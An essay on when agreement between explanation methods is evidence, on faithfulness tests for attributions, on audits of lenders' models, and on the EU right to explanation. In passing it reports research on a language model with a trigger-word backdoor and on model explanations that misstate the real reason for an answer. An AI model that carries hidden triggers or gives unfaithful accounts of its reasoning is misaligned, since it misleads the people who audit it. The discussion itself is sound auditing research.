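Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to instruments and experiments and justified it with arithmetic. If m independent lines of support each fail with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is pᵐ. For example, if three independent lines each fail 20% of the time, all three fail 0.8% of the time.

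Wimsatt also described a case where the lines of support were not really independent. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of natural selection between groups of animals, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles and found that selection between groups could overpower selection between individuals. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each biased against group selection, and every model made at least three of them. Both supporters and sceptics of group selection had built these models, so work done by different people isn't necessarily independent.

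Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe a similar case in microscopy. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure called the mesosome in bacteria, using light microscopes, electron microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. The observations had relied on a shared preparation technique, and most scientists now think that preparing the samples created the structure. A conclusion can still be true when the evidence for it shares a weakness. Six kinds of test gave early evidence that genes consist of DNA, but all used material that the researchers had purified in the same way. Critics blamed impurities, but the conclusion was right. Stegenga and Menon add that sharing an assumption does no harm if the assumption is well established.

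They also show that two pieces of evidence from unrelated methods can each support a hypothesis but count against it when combined. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. A blond hair at the scene raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does a drop of type A blood, but finding both lowers it to 33%. To rule this out, the two pieces of evidence must be conditionally independent, which means that for someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true, learning one piece would not change the probability of the other.

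Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni based a defence of agreement between models on a kind of independence that Harris (2021) argued is unfeasible in *The epistemic value of independent lies*. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts this criticism but holds that agreement can still raise confidence a little. High confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent of the others. Jonah Schupbach has proposed a different standard, under which a new method is useful if it could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. Harris (2025) examines the limits of that approach too, in *Robustness Reexamined*.

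Explanation methods have one advantage over Levins's models. They run the lender's actual model, so they are more like measuring instruments than theories. But each method also simplifies, for example by comparing the applicant with a baseline or fitting a straight line.

### What a second report adds

Suppose an auditor who can't see the loan formula wants to know whether years of employment matter to the lender's model, and starts by assuming a 50% chance that they do. Each explanation method flags 80% of the features that matter and 30% of those that don't. These rates are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others.

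If one method flags employment, the probability that it matters is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

If a second, conditionally independent method also flags it, the probability is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.64 / 0.73 = 88%

The second report adds less if the methods share errors. The simplest case is a second method that sometimes just copies the first:

| Relationship between the methods | Both flag it if it matters | Both flag it if it doesn't | Probability that it matters |
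|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 64% | 9% | 88% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 72% | 19.5% | 79% |
| The second always copies the first | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| The lender has tuned the model so that both flag employment regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |

SHAP and integrated gradients gave the refused applicant identical scores of −10, −12 and −8, and they belong in the third row. The two methods always agree on a model that adds up separate effects if both use the same average applicant as the baseline, so the second set of scores adds no new information about employment.

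Knowing how often each method is wrong is not enough to choose a row, because the probability also depends on how often the methods make the same errors. With the same rates of 80% and 30%, the probability after two reports could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. It is lowest when the methods always raise the same false alarms but never miss the same important feature, and two reports are then weaker evidence than one.

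If there is even a small chance of tuning, agreement among many methods can be weaker evidence than agreement among a few. Suppose the auditor thinks there is one chance in ten that the lender has tuned the model so that every method flags employment, and that otherwise the methods are independent. If one method flags employment, the probability that employment mattered is 69%. With two methods it is 79% and with three it is 82%, but with ten it is only 66%. Without tuning, ten methods that each miss an important feature one time in five would all flag it only 11% of the time, so such complete agreement is itself a sign of tuning. An auditor should find a few misses more reassuring, because tuning would have made every method flag employment.

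All of this assumes that the methods measure the same thing and that "matters" has a fixed meaning. Shanklin and colleagues showed that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a method's error rate also depends on the measure used.

### What the methods share

Explanation methods with different names can have a lot in common:

| What they share | Example | How they can all be wrong |
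|---|---|---|
| Artificial inputs | LIME and KernelSHAP | The model recognises inputs unlike real applications and responds to them with a harmless feature |
| Baseline | SHAP and integrated gradients | The lender picks a baseline of people who have also worked for 2 years, and both methods score employment at zero |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient × input | Retraining the model to mislead one of them misleads the others |
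| Code and data preparation | Any methods run on the same prepared data | A feature in the wrong column is wrong in every explanation |
| Provider | Any methods that the lender runs | The lender chooses the model version, the input, the settings and which results to show |

Methods can agree partly because their algorithms are similar. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, used Kendall's correlation to compare how several methods ranked words on five language tasks. On film reviews, with an older type of network, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.94 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, and 0.65 with LIME. The researchers left pairs like integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP out of their averages because the similar algorithms would have inflated those averages.

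Without those pairs, the average correlation was 0.43 for the older networks and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small version of a more modern language model. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which share a theory and both approximate Shapley values, had an average correlation of only 0.28.

Some researchers had rejected attention weights as explanations because the weights didn't match the results of other methods, and others had presented a closer match as an improvement. Neely and colleagues object that several different rankings can be equally faithful, and conclude that rank correlation can't measure the quality of an explanation unless the true ranking is available.

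Two accurate, independent methods will agree more often than they would by chance, because both tend to find the correct explanation, but two methods that share an error will too. The amount of agreement can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to test the methods on models whose correct explanations are already known.

### Choosing a more independent check

An auditor can still reduce what the methods share. The best method to pair with an attribution is usually a counterfactual that the auditor has tested. Suppose the lender reports a Shapley value of −12 for employment. The auditor changes employment from 2 years to 7.5, leaves income and debt unchanged, and the model approves the application. This test uses no baseline or gradient, and its one artificial input describes an ordinary person.

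The test is valuable mainly because it rarely confirms a feature that doesn't matter. If it confirms a feature that matters 80% of the time and one that doesn't only 1% of the time (say, because the auditor ran the wrong version of the model), a positive result alone gives a 98.8% probability that employment matters. Adding the attribution raises this only to 99.5%, though the attribution is still useful for comparing the applicant with the average one.

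A failed test says much less. Debt fails it, for example, although debt did lower this applicant's score.

Other pairings protect against one particular shared error:

- SHAP with the lender's baseline and SHAP with the auditor's random sample share almost everything except the baseline, so they are a good pair if the auditor suspects that the lender chose the baseline to suit itself.
- LIME and a method that learns only from past decisions, such as Rule of Thumb, don't share artificial inputs. They still share a provider if the lender selects the past decisions.
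- A gradient and a large, realistic change to the same feature examine the model at different distances from the applicant, so a bend like the one in the altered income term is less likely to mislead both.

This is close to Schupbach's standard, since each pairing tests a rival explanation of the agreement. But the less two methods have in common, the more likely they are to measure different things, and so to disagree without either being wrong. Methods that measure the same thing in the same way agree most easily, but their agreement is the weakest evidence.

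### Training a model so that its explanations agree

A lender can also make methods agree by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this openly, to spare data scientists from having to choose between conflicting explanations. They trained small neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

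Disagreement here means a low correlation between the scores from plain gradients and those from integrated gradients. The number λ sets the weight given to disagreement, and the main experiments used 0.5.

The training increased agreement, including on new cases and for methods not used in it. On California Housing, a house-price dataset, the share of feature pairs that plain gradients and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56% to 79%.

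Schwarzschild and colleagues tested faithfulness indirectly because they had no correct explanations to compare with. They added as many random "junk" features to the data as there were real ones, then counted how often each of six methods ranked at least one junk feature in its top five.

| Dataset | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy when trained for agreement | Accuracy of a linear model | Methods that ranked junk highly more often |
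|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 0 of 6 |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% | 0 of 6 |

Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points, although with a different measure of disagreement, accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's. On two datasets, the explanations ranked junk features highly as often or less often. The largest drop was for SmoothGrad on bank marketing, from 43.1% of cases to 0.1%.

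On California Housing, however, where agreement rose so much, SHAP put a junk feature in its top five in 20.4% of cases, up from 8.7%, and four other methods also got slightly worse. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't corrupt explanations, which is fair for the other two datasets but too generous for this one. The test is also weak, because it can't show whether the real features are in the right order, and because an explanation should include a junk feature if the network has learned to use it.

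The new networks were closer to linear, but that alone does not seem to explain why the methods agreed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear with a standard technique that keeps weights small, agreement hardly improved. This is consistent with the loan example, where methods disagreed about a perfectly linear score.

Training a model for agreement can be honest, and it doesn't favour any particular feature. It makes one method more like a copy of another, which at worst lowers the 88% in the probability example to 73%. The figure can fall to 50% only if the lender also chooses which feature the methods report. An auditor who hears that five methods agree should therefore ask whether anyone trained or selected the model for agreement.

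### Agreeing on the answer for different reasons

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, studied agreement between language models rather than between explanation methods. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked each for an answer and the clinical concepts behind it. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 9% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both.

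To measure faithfulness, Bolla and colleagues removed each cited concept from the question and asked it again. They counted a concept as a real cause if the answer changed, which happened for only 23% of the concepts. Across all questions and models, faithfulness scores tended to be lower when ten repeated answers were more consistent (rank correlation −0.47). The scores averaged 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones.

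Part of this effect may come from the measurements, because an unstable model can change its answer even when nothing has been removed. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent of the six models, departed from its usual answer in about 27% of repeated runs with nothing removed, and changed its answer in 28% of tests where a concept was removed. Its score could therefore be almost entirely noise. MedGemma's score can't be, because it departed from its usual answer in only 4% of repeated runs but changed it in 23% of tests.

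The test also misses concepts that matter but aren't necessary. If an applicant scores 90 under the loan formula, losing 10 points for any one feature won't reverse the approval, though every feature contributed to it. Similarly, an easy medical question may include several symptoms that each point to the right answer. This could explain why the models scored lowest on the questions that most of them answered correctly.

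The overlap of 9% is also hard to interpret, because a model's concepts from one run overlapped just as little with its concepts from another (3% to 14%, depending on the model). Either the models' stated reasons change a lot from run to run, or the comparison treats different wordings of one concept as different concepts. In either case, the low overlap doesn't show that two models reached the same answer through different reasoning.

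The study is little help in estimating how often agreeing attributions are wrong, because it compares the stated reasons of different models, while an attribution is a calculation about one model. But it does support a more limited warning that matching outcomes don't show why a decision was made. If two lenders refuse the same applicant, their agreement is no evidence that employment was the reason in either case. Similarly, ten identical refusals from one model don't confirm its explanation.

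### When agreement does go with correctness

Agreement can be a good guide when errors are scattered. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, tested this with charts, for which a program can calculate the right answer. They drew each chart in eight styles and asked three AI models the same question about every version. The more a model's eight answers agreed, the more likely its most common answer was to be correct. When one question that a model got right was compared with one that it got wrong, agreement was higher on the right one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

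They also proved when agreement guarantees a correct answer. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the model's errors on a question, then a most common answer with a probability above 1/L must be correct, because no wrong answer could be that common. Agreement above one half is therefore enough when L = 2, but no level is enough when L = 1, because all the errors can fall on one wrong answer. On the questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so agreement would typically have to exceed a threshold between 67% and 75% to guarantee a correct answer.

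The same reasoning applies to the top feature in an attribution. If two methods each pick a wrong feature at random, they pick the same one half the time when there are three features, but only about 5% of the time when there are 20. Agreement on the top feature is therefore much stronger evidence that the methods are right for a realistic credit model than for the loan example. But this holds only if the errors are random, and a shared baseline can push both methods towards the same wrong feature however many features there are.

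Khanbayov and Kurban also found that redrawing a chart gave a better signal than asking about the same image eight times. Most of the useful variation came from changing the software library that drew the chart, while many other style changes made no measurable difference. For attributions, this suggests that changing a baseline or a replacement value will usually reveal more than running the same method with ten random seeds.

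Agreement stopped being a sign of accuracy when they trained a model on it. They took the most common of a model's eight answers as the correct one and trained the model to give it. On chart types not in the training data, agreement rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of the most common answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. Other researchers had reported gains from similar training on natural images, so the result may not hold everywhere. It is still a stronger warning than the one from Schwarzschild and colleagues, because the right answers were available here.

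The most encouraging results for attributions come from Koenen and Wright's simulations, where integrated gradients and the Shapley-based methods agreed with each other and tracked the true effects. But the simulations left out correlated features and interactions, two of the main reasons several methods go wrong at once.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, three attribution methods agreed moderately well about the internal features of a language model, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But most of the associations between the attributions and the measured effects of changing those features were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This doesn't prove that the attributions were wrong, but the agreement between methods would have suggested a much clearer result. According to the paper, attributions are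 also likely to be better at detecting a feature's influence than at showing that it has none. An auditor should therefore be especially careful when several methods agree that a suspicious feature, such as sex, plays no part.

### Showing people a dissenting explanation

Disagreement can help a person decide whether to follow a model. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) proposes showing that person an explanation from a second model that reached the opposite conclusion. For the refused applicant, the second model could be the alternative formula from the previous section, which gives employment less weight and approves the loan with 54 points. A loan officer who saw both explanations would learn that the refusal depends on how heavily the lender weighs employment.

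They tested the idea with 178 people, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same predictions from a model that was wrong about 8 of the reviews. One group saw only these predictions, another also saw the words that supported each one, and a third saw those words plus a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words. A fourth group saw words for and against each prediction, all from the first model.

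People who saw the dissenting explanation followed significantly fewer of the 8 wrong predictions than people who saw a single explanation, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different. They also followed fewer wrong predictions than the group that saw both sides from one model, so the benefit didn't come only from having more information or seeing evidence against the prediction.

If accuracy stayed the same while people followed fewer wrong predictions, they must also have rejected more of the right ones, which makes the result less of an improvement. Reingold and colleagues picked only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the second model was right whenever the first was wrong. In ordinary use, both models would sometimes make the same mistake, so no disagreement would warn people. The study covers only one task, and the dissent came from a second model, so it doesn't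 show how people would react to two methods that disagree about the same model.

Disagreement is also easy to produce on purpose. Reingold and colleagues retrained a neural network on one review at a time and could reverse its prediction for that review in about 80% of cases, while keeping its overall accuracy at about 88%. A lawyer for a refused loan applicant could probably find a reasonably accurate model that approves the loan, just as a lender can find several methods that agree about the refusal. A model that disagrees is more informative if nobody trained it to disagree about that applicant.

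## Testing an explanation against the model

An auditor with access to the model can check an explanation without a second one, by working out what the model should do if the explanation is right and then seeing whether the model does it. Several standard tests are based on this idea, but each can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

### Removing features

The simplest tests remove features and record what happens to the output. Let s(x) measure how strongly the model supports its decision about case x, and let R be the features that the explanation ranks highest. Shanklin and colleagues define the main tests roughly as follows:

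- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A large drop suggests that the decision depended on R.
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R). A small drop suggests that R was enough to produce the decision.
- prediction gap = the average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is a copy of x with random changes to R. A large gap suggests that the output is sensitive to R.

The loan formula can't run without an income, so "without" has to mean "with some other value". The refused applicant is 22 points short of approval, and that shortfall can serve as s. This is the comprehensiveness of each feature under two ways of removing it:

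| Replacement value | Income | Years employed | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant's | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Zero | −40 | −8 | 20 |

An explanation scores best in the top row if it ranks employment first, and in the bottom row if it ranks debt first. If the test ignored signs, as the prediction gap does, income would rank first in the bottom row, at 40. The top row is the Shapley values with their signs reversed, so SHAP can't fail this test if it uses the average applicant as its baseline.

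Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, point out that for a wide class of these tests, somebody can define an explanation method that minimises the test's error and so gets the best possible score. If the test adds Gaussian noise and squares the errors, the best-scoring method is a form of LIME, and as the noise shrinks it becomes the plain gradient. A high score may therefore show only that the test and the method alter inputs in the same way, as Han and colleagues found in their experiments on life expectancy.

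Comprehensiveness also misses the effect of redundant features if the test removes them one at a time. Suppose a lender deducts the same number of points whether an applicant has one or both of two problems, and this applicant has both. Removing either problem alone leaves the deduction in place, so neither seems to matter.

### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a much weaker requirement, that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Either change should alter the heatmaps. Plain gradient heatmaps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative signals as it works back through the network from an output, hardly did. They had looked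 convincing largely because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any trained model.

The checks ended some misplaced confidence in attractive heatmaps, but passing them proves little. A method that gave every score the wrong sign would still pass, because its scores would change with the model's weights. The checks also assess a method in general, not the explanation in a particular file, so they don't reveal whether a lender has built its model to mislead SHAP.

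A correct method can also look suspicious if its top feature rarely changes when the model's weights do. Suppose an auditor replaces the three loan weights with random numbers between −1 and 1. Gradient × input would describe each random formula correctly, but it would still rank income first about 87% of the time, because the applicant's income is 40 while the debt is 10 and the years employed are 2.

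### Models with known behaviour

Researchers can test methods more strictly on models whose workings they already know. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand so that each showed one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. They ran attribution methods on 1,000 cases per network and measured the mean squared error against the expected scores. These are some of the results, where 0 is perfect:

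| Method | Weighted sum | Features that cancel others | Interacting features | Zeros that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

The last column covers cases where a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by that zero, so the feature's attribution is zero. In the column on cancelling features, KernelSHAP did far worse than the other Shapley method, although both estimate the same quantity. That network had 20 features, so KernelSHAP probably used too few samples.

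Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then scored each explanation method, with 1 meaning that all the attribution fell on the trigger. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. On a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

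The tests can also reveal faulty software. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a popular software library that applied one step of the calculation in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

But the expected scores depend on a baseline, which is zero in most of these tests. For the loan formula, a zero baseline gives expected scores of 40, 8 and −20. SHAP with the average applicant as baseline gives −10, −12 and −8, which are correct for that baseline but would count as a mean squared error of about 1,015. Similarly, Shapley's rule divides the credit for an interaction among the features involved, so some of its measured error on interacting features is probably just a different division of credit.

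Results on hand-built networks, good or bad, may not carry over to trained ones. For cancelling features, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks but only 0.060 on networks that had learned the same task from data.

### Predicting the output from real cases

Rawal and colleagues wanted a test that needs neither artificial inputs nor a known correct answer. They call it AXE, and it works like this:

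1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation, ignoring signs.
2. Hide all the other features in a set of real cases.
3. Find the k cases most similar to the explained case on the features that remain.
4. Predict the model's output for the explained case from its outputs for those k cases.
5. Compare the prediction with the actual output, and repeat for other cases to get an accuracy.

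In their illustration, real cases form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts yes whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation for the case (2, 2) ranks the first feature highest, the most similar cases come from the two clusters on the right, the model predicts yes for all of them, and the score is about 1. If the explanation ranks the second feature highest, the most similar cases come from the two upper clusters, the model predicts no for half of them, and the score is about 0.5. The prediction gap is zero for both explanations unless the noise is large enough to push the first feature below zero, and at that noise level many of the altered inputs no longer resemble real cases.

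Rawal and colleagues also scored four conflicting explanations of one person's diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP got 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. These scores are coarse for a single decision, because each neighbour accounts for 0.2 of the score.

#### Detecting manipulated explanations

The main experiment used ten models like those Slack and colleagues built, which decide real cases by race or gender but artificial inputs by harmless decoy features. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand, some ranking the sensitive feature first and others a decoy, and checked which kind each test scored higher on average. For all ten models, AXE scored the correct explanations, those that ranked the sensitive feature first, between 0.955 and 1.000, and the decoy explanations between 0.680 and 0.765.

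The prediction gap gave the wrong result for three of the ten models. A companion measure, which changes the unimportant features and counts a small gap as a good score, gave the wrong result for seven. Both measures run the model on artificial inputs, so a model that distorts LIME or SHAP explanations can distort these measures too. Even for three of the seven models where the prediction gap gave the right result, explanations that ranked some other irrelevant feature first scored at least as high as the correct ones.

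Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present the same results in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* and conclude that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. This conclusion is too strong. These models suit AXE, as they suited Rule of Thumb, because a single feature decided every real case. The experiment also compared averages over many explanations, while an auditor may have only one.

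#### Close proxies

Like Rule of Thumb, AXE can wrongly credit features that predict the model's output but that the model doesn't use. If x₂ always equals x₁, the two features pick out the same neighbours, so AXE scores them equally even if the model uses only x₁. AXE also can't distinguish the loan formula based on income from the one based on tax.

AXE scores an explanation that relies on a close but imperfect proxy only slightly lower than one that names the feature the model uses. Suppose a lender decides by sex alone, and 95% of applicants have a job title typical of their sex. With enough neighbours, an explanation that ranks sex first scores 100%, and one that ranks job title first scores about 95%. An auditor who is shown only the lender's job-title explanation and its score has little reason to doubt it.

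The published results show a milder form of this. On real cases, the ten models used only the sensitive feature, yet the irrelevant features scored between 0.53 and 0.79, so a score of 0.79 is not evidence that a model uses a feature. On the Communities and Crime data, features that were neither sensitive nor decoys scored slightly higher than the decoys.

AXE still has a use despite this objection, because it was designed to find the features that best help people predict the model, and a proxy can help them do that. But an auditor who suspects discrimination should also score explanations that the lender didn't offer, starting with one that ranks sex first. The most informative applicants are those whose job title is untypical of their sex, who would number about 50 among 1,000 applicants. If the decisions follow sex in all 50 cases, job title isn't the reason.

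If a proxy always matches the feature it stands for, tests on real cases can't separate their effects. The auditor then has to change one feature and leave the other alone, which creates the kind of artificial input that a manipulated model can detect. Such a test works only if the model treats artificial inputs as it treats real ones. I know of no test that avoids both problems, so an auditor should run one on real cases and one on artificial cases.

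Like Rule of Thumb, AXE also has trouble with combinations, and it can miss features that matter only together unless n is large enough to include them all. It ignores signs, so it would give the same score whether an explanation showed debt as helping or hurting the refused applicant.

### When the tests conflict

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures on four public tabular datasets. The first was the prediction gap. The second, ablation, corrupts features in order of their rank and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls. The third measures how similar each set of explanations is to the other sets. The three measures produced rankings of the explanations that agreed little with one another. The explanations came from three attribution methods and four baselines.

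On a dataset of spam emails, the baseline that scored best on the prediction gap depended on how many top features the test altered. One gave the best explanations for up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third above that. With one kind of noise, random explanations scored better than one of the real ones. The similarity measure has a different flaw, which Barr and colleagues acknowledge: it favours the candidate most like the others, so if most candidates are poor, it will probably pick a poor one.

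They also ran a test with a known answer. They took correct explanations of a simple linear model and swapped in another case's explanation for a growing share of cases. Only the ablation score got steadily worse. The prediction gap rose and fell, perhaps partly because adding equal noise to the features tests only the weights, while the correct explanations multiplied each weight by the feature's value. For the refused applicant, income ranks first when weights are multiplied by values, but employment ranks first by weight alone.

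#### Why they conflict

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. They also consider whether people disagree about what faithfulness is, or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. But the eight measures they analyse all compare the explanation with the model's outputs, and they define different quantities, so more careful measurement wouldn't make them agree.

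A credit example from their paper shows the problem. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally, so a letter that states two reasons will mention missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. The removal tests disagree about which letter is better:

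| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments and short credit history | 7 | 6.5 |

The first pair raises the risk more by itself, but removing the second pair lowers it further. Both results are correct. The first pair is better if the letter is meant to give reasons that were enough to produce a high score, and the second is better if it is meant to tell the applicant what to fix.

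This conflict can't arise with the loan formula, because the formula adds up its features. In a model like that, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of any set of features sum to the same total (30 points here, with the average applicant's values as replacements), so an explanation that does better on one also does better on the other. If the two tests rank explanations of the same length in opposite orders, the model combines features in some other way.

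Shanklin and colleagues also construct a model with four features and three explanations, each of which scores best on a different test. One explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero, but it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the three. Keeping only its top two features produces an output of just 1 out of 20.

An auditor shouldn't settle such a conflict by counting how many tests an explanation passes. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures of faithfulness with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly, so passing three similar tests may be little more evidence than passing one. As with baselines and other settings, the auditor should choose the tests before seeing the scores.

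### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in words, but tests of these explanations conflict too. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of faithfulness disagreed on 48% of cases in one dataset, averaged over four models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used two automated judges to rate the same 10,276 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that models wrote after receiving various kinds of hint. One judge rated about 83% of them faithful and the other about 70%. Agreement between the judges was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

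Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid judging the text. They ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to nearby questions. For example, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, which is another language model, then predicts the answer for a real patient who differs in one or two details. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it, and the result is

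gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is a third, because it has removed a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For one model with a gain of 36%, they estimated that even a perfect observer could have reached only 78%.

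Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 had the car swerve and kill the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it came from information that another capable model could supply. That model may have had similar reasons for its answer, or both explanations may simply have been sensible accounts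 of the question.

Like AXE, this test measures prediction, so an explanation can pass by describing a close proxy for the real reason. Its results are also averages, so if a lender used a language model to refuse the loan, an average gain of 37% would be weak evidence about one applicant's letter. The auditor would do better to test the letter directly by changing the feature it names and resubmitting the application.

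### Matching the test to the claim

The right test depends on what the explanation claims:

| Claim | What could refute it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employment accounts for −12 of the 30-point gap | Recalculating the score with the stated baseline and settings | Whether the baseline was a fair choice |
| These features were enough for the refusal | An approval when they stay fixed and the others take realistic values | Whether other features would also have been enough |
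| The refusal depended on these features | Little or no change in the score when realistic values replace them | Which of them mattered, and whether the replacements were fair |
| This method reflects what a model has learned | The same explanation after randomising the weights, where a change was due | Whether the explanation is correct |
| This method handles interacting features | Wrong scores on a hand-built model with a matching baseline | How it performs on the lender's model |
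| These features predict the model's decisions | Low accuracy in AXE | Whether the model uses them or a proxy |
| The model ignores sex | A different score when only sex changes | Whether it uses a proxy, or recognises the test |
| An income of 62 would have secured the loan | A refusal at 62 with everything else unchanged | Why the lender chose this counterfactual |
| The published formula makes the decisions | One case where the formula and the model differ | Cases that the auditor didn't try |
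| The language model's stated reason explains its answer | Answers to nearby questions that contradict the reason | Whether a different reason predicts the same answers |

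## What people outside the company can demand and verify

Most of the tests described so far need access to the model, but a rejected applicant may have only the rejection letter. The law determines what else the applicant can demand.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

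The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the score it had given a woman known as CK. The company replied that its method was a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also included a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

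In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which the Vienna court had referred to it, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a genuine right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, however complex the system is. A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. "An income of 62 would have secured this loan" is an explanation of that kind.

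The words "actually applied" mean that a company cannot use one model to make a decision and explain a different one. If the Vienna court confirms that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the one used in the decision. CK can also demand a copy of the credit profile that the phone company received.

However, the Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to check that it is true. The CJEU did not include this requirement in its answer, and it did not adopt the expert's list. CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation but may not be entitled to the information needed to check it.

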